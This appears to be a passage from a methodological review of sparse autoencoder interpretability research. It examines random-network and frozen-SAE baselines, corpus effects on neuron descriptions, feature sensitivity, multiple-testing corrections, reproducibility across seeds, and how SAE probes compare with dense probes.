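A latent active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

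Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random ones and did not rise in the same way. Entropy alone does not measure meaning, since the control with inconsistent word vectors had high entropy throughout. It is more informative when considered together with description scores. In random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. In the trained network, some latents had both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they responded to many different words and a description still predicted when they would respond. An average over 100 latents does not reveal this group.

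### Are the random network's latents real?

Many researchers were unimpressed when the paper came out. In an early 2025 forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters pointed out that the examples printed for random networks were all single-token latents, the easiest kind to score. They blamed the evaluation method and expected the latents of real language models to be of far higher quality. Their view is mostly compatible with Heap and colleagues' claim, which is about the scores.

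A more interesting reply is that the random network's latents are perfectly real. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiply x by any weight matrix W:

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The output is again a sum of a few directions, with the same z. The directions have changed from D to WD, but an SAE can still look for them. Text has this kind of structure before any network processes it, because each passage uses only a few of the words in the language. An SAE on a random network may therefore correctly find structure that comes from the text.

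Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and GloVe word vectors through small random networks with a nonlinearity. The outputs were, if anything, easier to express as short sums than the inputs. This held even for Gaussian noise, which suggests that random networks can also create some apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

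Even if the latents are real, their descriptions may be wrong. One latent is active on "papers", and its description correctly names the word. Another is active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, but its description mentions common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". A third is active on "Stark" in Starkville and Tony Stark, but its description is about people or entities with authority over something. Descriptions for the trained model have errors too, but these examples show how a simple latent can get an abstract-sounding description.

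There is also older evidence that random networks do look different from trained ones. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with random weights. They found many single-token latents, and some that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or other recognizable text, which they could not make much sense of. Their auto-interpretability scores separated the random model from the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones.

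Heap and colleagues reply that language is unusual because rare words often correspond to rare concepts. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to a rare symbol in the input, so a network has to compute it. This seems right, and it suggests that a random-network baseline is most needed when the concepts people look for closely match symbols in the input, because a random network will do well in those cases.

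### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized the SAE instead. Each latent has an encoder vector, which helps determine when the latent is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They built three baselines:

- The **frozen decoder** has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns.
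- The **soft-frozen decoder** starts with random directions and may adjust them, but each must keep a cosine of at least .8 with its starting point.
- The **frozen encoder** has random encoder vectors. The thresholds for activity and the decoder still learn.

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (.87 for the baselines against .90 for the SAEs), sparse probing (.69 against .72) and causal editing (.73 against .72). The interpretability score is how accurately a language model, given a latent's description, sorts 100 passages, half of which activate the latent. Sparse probing trains a classifier on only the latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Causal editing tests whether swapping some latents at the word "Paris" for those at "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak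 French.

The detailed results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B are less uniform:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | .852 | .721 | .720 |
| Frozen decoder | .570 | .692 | .554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | .785 | .659 | .728 |
| Frozen encoder | .475 | .638 | .641 |

The .69 comes from the frozen decoder and the .73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and taking the best of the three for each measure favours the baselines. The soft-frozen SAE's interpretability score averaged .88 in this setting, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above .7, and random guessing would score .5.

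The causal editing scores need their own baseline. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that never changes anything gets (0 + 1)/2 = .5. In one of the paper's runs, a frozen-decoder SAE on Llama 3 8B failed completely, with an explained variance of .000 and probing accuracy at chance. It still scored .485 on causal editing, close to this baseline, while the fully trained version scored .527. Relative to .5, the frozen decoder in the table retains about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage, and only the soft-frozen decoder matches it.

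Some of the remaining gaps may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated standard evaluations on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two single scores had to differ by at least .016 in auto-interpretability or .035 in sparse probing before the difference was reliable. By that standard, the gap between .87 and .90 in auto-interpretability is real and the gap between .69 and .72 in sparse probing may not be, although the two papers' procedures differ somewhat. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across layers and models with three seeds each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. "Match" therefore slightly overstates the result. It is more defensible to say that the gaps are small for SAEs with such severe handicaps.

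### How much a partly frozen SAE can learn

One objection to these baselines is that they are far from random. In the frozen decoder, a trained encoder chooses among 73,728 random directions. If it picked 160 of them regardless of the activation, they would capture on average 160/2304, or about 7%, of the squared length of a vector with 2,304 coordinates. With uniformly random directions, the frozen decoder explained .430 of the variance, so most of its performance comes from the encoder selecting suitable directions. (The .570 in the table comes from random directions drawn to resemble real activations.) Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend on when a latent is active, so a trained encoder can score well on both.

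The soft-frozen decoder has even more room. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of .8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They take this as evidence that the SAE can't align with meaningful features. But a cosine of .8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, and in a space this large it can turn towards anything. If w₀ is the random start and f is a feature at a right angle to it, the SAE may learn

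$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

This vector has length 1, stays within the limit and has a cosine of .6 with f. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically have a cosine of only about .09. A soft-frozen latent can thus point substantially towards a feature while staying "near" its random start.

Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the limit. At a cosine of .95, which still permits a learned component of .31, explained variance fell from .785 to .691, sparse probing from .659 to .637 and causal editing from .728 to .681. These small drops suggest that similar scores are possible with little learning in the decoder, but they don't show that no learning is needed. Measuring what chance alone achieves would require a baseline with both the encoder and decoder frozen.

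The baselines test the narrower but important claim that a latent's decoder direction is the model's own direction for a concept. Researchers often assume this when they add the decoder direction to activations to steer the model. If an SAE with arbitrary directions gets nearly the same description scores, those scores are poor evidence for the claim. Other researchers have begun to use the test. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to vectors describing places on the Earth's surface, includes 18 runs with frozen decoders alongside 90 ordinary ones.

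### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the right number of active ones, though these numbers are unknown for real models. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction was close enough to it.

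When every feature was equally common, three of the four architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) reached an explained variance of about .67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK found 3. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. Although all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%.

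These SAEs captured more of the data than the 7 to 9% suggests, because the features they found were almost all among the most common. Under the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for about 50 to 59% of all feature occurrences. The version with equally common features is stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while learning the wrong directions, because there an SAE can't capture most occurrences by finding only a few features.

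Explained variance can still help identify the better of two SAEs, even though no particular value guarantees that either has found the right features. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues test the same architectures on a synthetic benchmark with more realistic correlations between features. With 20 active latents, the four rank in the same order by explained variance as by recovery, from TopK (.897 and .644) down to Matryoshka (.773 and .309). TopK's success doesn't carry over to language models, though, where its frozen versions came about as close to its trained version as other architectures' frozen versions did to theirs.

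### What a tie refutes

When a null model scores just as high, we can't infer from a high score that the latents reflect learned computation, though they still may. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs capture nothing beyond what they find in random transformers, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

A measure can be useful for ranking trained SAEs even if a frozen SAE scores nearly as well on it. On synthetic data, Chanin found that sparse probing scores rose with how well SAEs recovered the true features. The rank correlations were between about .5 and .9 on the features the SAEs had room to represent.

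When trained and random networks score alike on one measure, the best response is to find another that distinguishes them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or higher. About 52% of latents were stable. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, but auto-interpretability scores could still be high.

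Stability across seeds also has a weakness, which appears only against a different null. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (Neeraj and Sarkar, 2026) compares SAEs trained on a network that classifies sprays of particles from a collider with SAEs trained on an untrained copy and on shuffled activations. Halfway through the network's main layers, 6.0% of the latents from the real activations reappeared with another seed, compared with 21.9% of those from shuffled activations. Shuffling breaks the links between coordinates, so the SAEs tend to learn the coordinate axes, which every seed can find again.

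Their other tests separated the trained network from both nulls. They removed each latent's contribution and measured the change in the network's output, and they checked whether its activity followed known physical quantities. At the last of the main layers, the results were:

| Measure | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a causal effect | 7.5% | 0.27% | 0.37% |
| Latents aligned with a physical quantity | 14.8% | 0.05% | 4.1% |

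These percentages are evidence about the latents as a group. After correcting for the thousands of latents tested, Neeraj and Sarkar could not certify any individual latent as causal, aligned and reproducible.

Neeraj and Sarkar nearly reported otherwise. Their original causal test compared each latent with random directions spread evenly over all 128 coordinates, and 58 latents passed all three criteria. But that test also passed between 9% and 63% of ordinary latents, when it should have passed 5%. The network's activations vary mainly along a few directions, so an evenly random direction mostly misses whatever the output depends on, and almost any latent beats it. When they instead used random directions that vary the way the activations do, and also compared the latents with ones from shuffled activations, the number that passed fell from 58 to zero.

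## Selecting which neurons and features to show

Neeraj and Sarkar tested thousands of latents and could certify none of them individually. A paper that prints examples needs only a few latents that look convincing, and a large SAE offers millions to choose from. Someone has to decide which neurons or latents to display, which inputs to print beside each one, and which collection of text to take those inputs from. Readers draw a different inference from each decision:

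| What someone selects | What readers infer | How the selection can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons or latents on display | The others are much the same | The researchers may have picked the clearest ones |
| The inputs beside each one | It responds to this concept, and only to this concept | Weaker activations may look different, and inputs that it misses never appear |
| The text that the inputs come from | It would respond to the same concept in other text | Each corpus covers a small part of the language |

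Choosing which units to display has the same weakness as choosing bias queries, because researchers can include a striking case in the table and leave out the dull ones.

### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of the corpus in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's last layer produces a 768-coordinate vector that researchers often use to summarize the whole sentence. For each coordinate, or neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the ten sentences with the highest values.

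The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In the top sentences from the novels, somebody took an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a clear description of neuron 221 and no reason to doubt it.

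To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. Some of the top-activating sets were the sentences that most activated a random direction in the 768-dimensional space instead of a neuron.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
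|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| The top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Anywhere in the corpus | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The low figure for random sentences means that the annotators didn't invent most of the patterns. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so finding a pattern isn't evidence that the neuron is a special unit of BERT's processing. The patterns also depended on the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The table has only 25 neuron sets, so the average must either cover fewer than 25 neurons or count several patterns within the same corpus.

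They propose three causes. One is that each corpus is idiosyncratic. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector, so the top sentences from different corpora lie in different parts of the space. Pooling the corpora wouldn't solve this. When they compared two corpora on the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, a pooled top ten would come entirely from one corpus.

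Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along a direction may therefore share a topic just because their vectors are close together, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the similarities among top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The overlap averaged .026 for directions with a pattern and .010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant (p = .0004), but both values are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is hard to say how many of the patterns this explains.

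Unusual sentences make the problem worse. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% or 10%.

The last cause is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so the number of patterns reported depends partly on the annotator.

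Some directions in BERT do keep their association with particular tokens across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues also split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less common from group to group. In a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron and token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four corpora, compared with roughly one in a hundred million expected by chance if the corpora were independent. Fewer than a tenth of the trends found in one corpus therefore hold up in all four.

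### Weak activations and missed cases

A description such as "active on the Golden Gate Bridge" can fail in two ways. The latent may be active where the bridge doesn't come up, or inactive where it does. Precision and sensitivity measure these separately:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active inputs with the concept}}{\text{all active inputs}} \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{active inputs with the concept}}{\text{all inputs with the concept}}$$

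Suppose a corpus has a million passages, 2,000 of which mention the bridge, and a latent is active on 1,000 passages, 600 of which mention the bridge. As a description of the latent, "mentions the bridge" has a precision of 60% and a sensitivity of 30%. Yet the 20 passages with the strongest activations could all mention the bridge. They are only 2% of the active passages, and they exclude the 1,400 bridge passages on which the latent is inactive.

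The auto-interpretability score often doesn't reflect this either. If an evaluator tested the description on 100 random inactive passages from this corpus, there would be only about a 13% chance of including even one missed case.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. To measure precision, which they call specificity, they had another model rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the latent's description) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the descriptions well, and weaker ones less well. For instance, the bridge latent was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

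Templeton and colleagues are not too worried about this, because the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to steer the model, but it is less convincing if someone wants to use a latent as an alarm and must choose the activation level that triggers it. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, because generating text about a concept in an unbiased way is difficult. As a basic check, they tried the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the latent was active each time.

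Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, turned this kind of check into an automatic test:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the latent is active, ten of them from the top.
2. Have a language model write ten new passages like these, without giving it a description of the latent.
3. Record the share of new passages on which the latent is active.

Leaving out the description matters because a low sensitivity score could otherwise mean that the description was wrong. In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had an auto-interpretability score of at least .9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of .5 or less, including 23 with .2 or less.

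The new passages could have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which was which. Among 62 passages that had failed to activate their latent, the judges called 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than to poor imitation.

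Ten passages per latent is a small sample. If the passages were independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of .8 would score .5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 latents that scored this low may have been unlucky. Bad luck can't explain the 23 that scored .2 or less, since such a latent would score that low only about once in 13,000 tries. Tian and colleagues write that "many" interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but in their data the share is about 6% at the .5 cutoff, and most of the latents they tested did well.

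Among the latents one study tested, average sensitivity was .85 to .87 in the widest SAEs and .92 to .94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents. Nobody knows whether sensitivity also declines with width among the latents it did not test. The study dropped any latent with fewer than 15 active passages in two million tokens, and any that often went silent when its passages were shortened. This removed 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs and 51% in the narrower ones. A known effect of the penalty on the number of active latents could contribute to the decline. A wide SAE may have both a latent for mathematics and a latent for algebra, and the penalty encourages the mathematics latent to stay silent when the algebra latent is active, though its top examples would still all be about mathematics.

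### Searching thousands of latents

Researchers often start from a concept and look for a latent that matches it. Suppose someone has texts labeled as positive or negative and tests each of an SAE's 65,536 latents for a correlation with the label, counting p < .05 as a hit. If no latent has anything to do with sentiment, the expected number of hits is still

$$65{,}536 \times 0.05 \approx 3{,}277$$

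With 100 texts, the strongest of 65,536 latents unrelated to a label would typically correlate with it at about .4, assuming the latents are independent and their values roughly normal. If a paper reports only this latent, readers see a respectable correlation with a tiny p-value and don't learn that 65,535 others were tested.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

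$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

A latent must then have a p-value below about 7.6 in ten million. This threshold keeps the chance of any false hit at or below 5%, but it discards many real, moderately strong associations. Researchers who want a list of promising latents can usually accept a few false ones, as long as they know roughly how many there are. They can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of hits that are false.

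Without any correction, the share of hits that are false can be very high. Suppose 1,000 of the 65,536 latents are related to sentiment and the test detects 80% of them, giving 800 true hits. The other 64,536 latents contribute about 3,227 false hits, so about four out of five hits are false.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It correlates with the other latents in the same way as the original, but the researcher generates it without looking at the labels, so it can't contain any information about them beyond what the real latents already supply. The procedure has four steps:

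1. Generate a knockoff for every latent.
2. Train one classifier on the latents and the knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Keep the latents with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here, # is the number of latents that meet the condition, and q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. A useless latent is equally likely to get a larger or smaller weight than its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W far below zero therefore estimates how many useless latents have W equally far above zero.

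Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 film-review sentences and an SAE on Pythia 70M, with q = .1. The threshold was .158, and 129 of 512 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −.158 or lower, since 12 would have given 13/129, just over .1. If the assumptions hold, at most about 13 of the 129 should be false on average.

Those assumptions are doubtful here. The guarantee requires knockoffs that follow the same distribution as the latents, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution. SAE latents are exactly zero on many inputs (one of the top ten was active on only 5% of them), which no normal distribution can reproduce. The result also covers only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, less than 2% of the dictionary.

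The paper also concludes that about 75% of the latents it examined carry no signal about sentiment. The method can't establish this, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. A latent that duplicates another may be rejected because the classifier can use the other one. Enkhbayar also reports that the average absolute value of W was 5.4 times as large for the selected latents as for the rejected ones, and takes this as a sign of real separation. Some separation is inevitable, because W determined the selection. Taking the top quarter of values from pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2.

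Even with better knockoffs, the method would detect only an association with the label, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

### Whether the same latents come back

A displayed latent may be real in one SAE but absent from another, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured what happens when only the random seed for those weights changes. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the paired vectors as similar as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least .7 each time.

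On Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them, and on Llama 3 8B, two with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Even when nine SAEs were trained, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. SAEs with the older penalty on total activation shared a larger fraction of their latents than TopK SAEs did, and larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction.

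Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored .865, even though its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only .10. Paulo and Belrose say they chose the examples of low-similarity pairs by looking for latents whose descriptions scored as high as possible in one SAE and as low as possible in the other. This example therefore shows that a latent can be easy to describe without being reproducible, but not that this is typical.

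Agreement between retrained SAEs looks higher in the GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, where a latent had a match in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Their matching rule was more lenient, since it compared only decoder vectors and let several latents match the same one. But they also used a different model and a smaller dictionary, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 42% and 75% comes from the matching rule.

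Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much is lost by ignoring the latents that almost never reappear. These unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

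Together, however, unstable latents cover much the same region of the space in every SAE, so they aren't simply noise. Each SAE divides that region differently. Suppose one SAE has three latents at right angles to one another, and another has a latent along their diagonal. The diagonal latent has a cosine of only .58 with each of the three, so it counts as unmatched, although it lies entirely in the space they span. In such cases the region is a property of the activations, but the individual latents that cover it depend partly on chance during training.

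The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on a little data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With one common design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched latents was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller sizes, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that another SAE would contain the same latents.

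Even 29% may overstate the agreement between the SAEs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting weights would probably agree less. They recommend an explicit reproducibility check for any study of individual latents.

### What a chosen example can prove

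Choosing examples is defensible when the claim is that something exists, because a single case is enough to prove it, however long the search took, as with Mayo's white swan. Templeton and colleagues present their first four latents to show "that interpretable features exist". They say that they chose the four for their straightforward interpretations and that the four are not meant to represent the rest. The paper prints passages from the 20 strongest activations and links to a larger random sample.

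Later in the paper, they describe how they searched for latents on particular topics. Their main method was to write a prompt about the topic and look at the most active latents. They often added prompts on other subjects and discarded any latent that was also active on those. This is an efficient way to find a latent for deception or flattery, but it doesn't measure how common such latents are.

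A search through millions of candidates can turn up a good match by luck, so even a claim that a latent exists needs a test on material not used in the search. The Golden Gate Bridge latent passes that test. Of the roughly 34 million latents in its SAE, it had the highest average activation on each of the translated Wikipedia passages. Setting it to ten times its maximum value also made the model describe itself as the bridge. The claim that this SAE contains a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is about as well established as any in the field. The example can't show whether another SAE trained on the same model would have the same latent.

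The claim that clear latents exist is also a weak one for a dictionary this large. About 12 million of its 34 million latents were ever active in the researchers' sample. If only one in a thousand of those were as clear as the bridge latent and the rest were unintelligible, there would still be 12,000 excellent examples to choose from.

Only a random sample can show whether the chosen examples are typical. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand, and found the neurons much harder to interpret. They also compared automatic description scores for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and the latents scored significantly better on average. A random sample of 100 is enough to estimate a proportion to within about ten percentage points, however large the dictionary. But neurons are a weak baseline, since the latents of random networks can also get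 high description scores.

Templeton and colleagues also describe a later example as "somewhat cherry-picked". In it, the model has to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The most influential latents included ones for Bryant, Los Angeles, California and capitals, which looks like a chain of reasoning. With a different comparison answer, the same analysis could bring up latents for trivia questions or places in general, and for some other prompts it revealed no intermediate steps. They don't report how many prompts they tried, so the example shows that such chains can appear, but not how often.

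Summaries tend to drop qualifications, so a claim that some features have a property becomes a claim about features in general. The paper's list of key results includes the sentence "The resulting features are highly abstract". Read literally, this describes the millions of latents the SAEs produced. But the evidence for abstraction comes mostly from latents that the researchers looked for, such as one that is active on errors in several programming languages. They used random samples to measure how well descriptions fit the latents, and even latents that respond to a single word score well on that measure. The evidence supports the narrower claim that some of the resulting features are highly abstract.

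Templeton and colleagues make one kind of frequency claim properly, by fixing a list of concepts first and then checking how many have a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Because the list of boroughs existed before the search, the researchers couldn't raise the figure by choosing which boroughs to mention.

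## Comparing sparse features with dense activations

An SAE loses some of the information in the activations, and the London boroughs without a latent are probably an example. Researchers accept the loss because they expect latents to be easier to understand and use. Whether latents turn out to be more useful depends on what they are compared with, because an SAE can outperform a handful of raw neurons and still do worse than the whole activation.

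### Three probes for the same concept

Suppose we want to detect French text from an activation with 2,304 coordinates, for which somebody has trained an SAE with 65,536 latents. We could train a probe on any of these:

- k latents, chosen because their values differ most between French and other texts
- k neurons, chosen from the 2,304 coordinates in the same way
- the dense activation, meaning all 2,304 coordinates

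If one SAE latent gives 88% accuracy, one neuron 65% and a probe on the dense activation 96% (invented numbers), the latent is 23 points better than the neuron and 8 points worse than the dense probe. A paper could report either comparison under the heading "SAEs help with detection", but only the comparison with the neuron would support it.

Single neurons are a weak baseline because a concept's direction can be spread across many of them. If the direction for French has equal weight on all 2,304 coordinates, its cosine with any one coordinate axis is 1/√2304, or about 0.02. Rotating the activations could align that direction with an axis and make a one-neuron probe far more accurate, without changing what a dense linear probe can achieve. An SAE that beats k neurons has therefore concentrated the concept in fewer units, which helps with inspecting those units but doesn't make the SAE a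 better detector than a dense linear probe.

Sparse latents can't contain more information than the dense activation, because the encoder computes them from it. If a probe on the latents beats a good dense probe, it must be because the latents present the information in a form that is easier to learn from, for instance when there are few labeled examples.

The comparison also depends on k, the number of latents the probe uses. SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs, includes probes on one, two and five latents. For one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin got average accuracies of .722, .773 and .852 on the suite's original five datasets. A dense probe with an accuracy of .80 would beat this SAE at k = 1 and k = 2 but lose to it at k = 5.

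### Dense probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with dense probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The questions included whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a sentence is grammatical. Both kinds of probe used Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each prompt. The researchers trained each SAE probe by logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They trained the dense probes with five methods: logistic regression, regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small MLP.

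They compared the two sides with a rule they call the "quiver of arrows":

1. Train every dense method on a dataset and score each one on validation examples.
2. Pick the method with the highest validation AUROC and record its AUROC on separate test examples.
3. Add the SAE probes to the collection and repeat.
4. Average the change in test AUROC over all datasets.

The rule measures how much a researcher would gain from having SAEs available. With plenty of balanced training data, it picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

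Adding several candidates can make results worse, because one may come first on the validation examples by luck and then do less well on the test examples. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this may put SAE probes at a disadvantage. They add that SAEs also trailed when they skipped the rule and compared one good SAE probe with one good baseline.

Picking the best SAE on the test data would have introduced the opposite bias. Suppose a dense probe has a true AUROC of .905, six SAE probes each have a true AUROC of .900, and sampling error shifts each test score independently by about .01. The highest of the six SAE scores will average about .913, so SAEs will appear to win by about .008 even though each is actually worse by .005. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that such selection could have misled them, but they don't say how large the effect would have been on their datasets.

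Some of their own choices could also have affected the result. They used layer 20 because the dense probes did best there, which may favour them. They also used test scores, averaged over all datasets, to choose which SAEs and values of k to study, which slightly favours the SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes in harder conditions, where an interpretable set of inputs might make up for poor data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The rule then chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but there was still no average gain. When they corrupted the training labels or tested on a different kind of text, the validation examples were no longer a reliable guide to test performance, so they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe. The SAE probe again did no better, and it often generalized worse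 to the changed text. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of .99 in English but .64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase.

### A stronger opponent

Bricken and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. For each latent and each coordinate of the dense activation, they took the highest value over all the tokens in a prompt instead of the value at the last token. A latent's highest value indicates whether the concept came up anywhere in the prompt, but an arbitrary coordinate's highest value indicates very little, so this was a poor way to give the dense probe access to every token.

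Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one. If x_t is the activation at token t, their probe computes

$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe looks for there. The share of datasets on which SAEs won depended heavily on which side could use the whole prompt:

| SAE probe | Dense probe | SAE wins |
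|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or weighted tokens, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

A reader who saw only the middle row would conclude that SAEs are quite often the better choice. But these percentages reflect small counts. They fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, though the paper mentions 60 datasets.

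SAEs helped the researchers notice problems in the data. One latent seemed to activate on ungrammatical text, but its activity often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labeled for grammaticality. Many of the sentences where the two differed were in fact ungrammatical, and a vote among three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. Logistic regression on the dense activations revealed the same errors.

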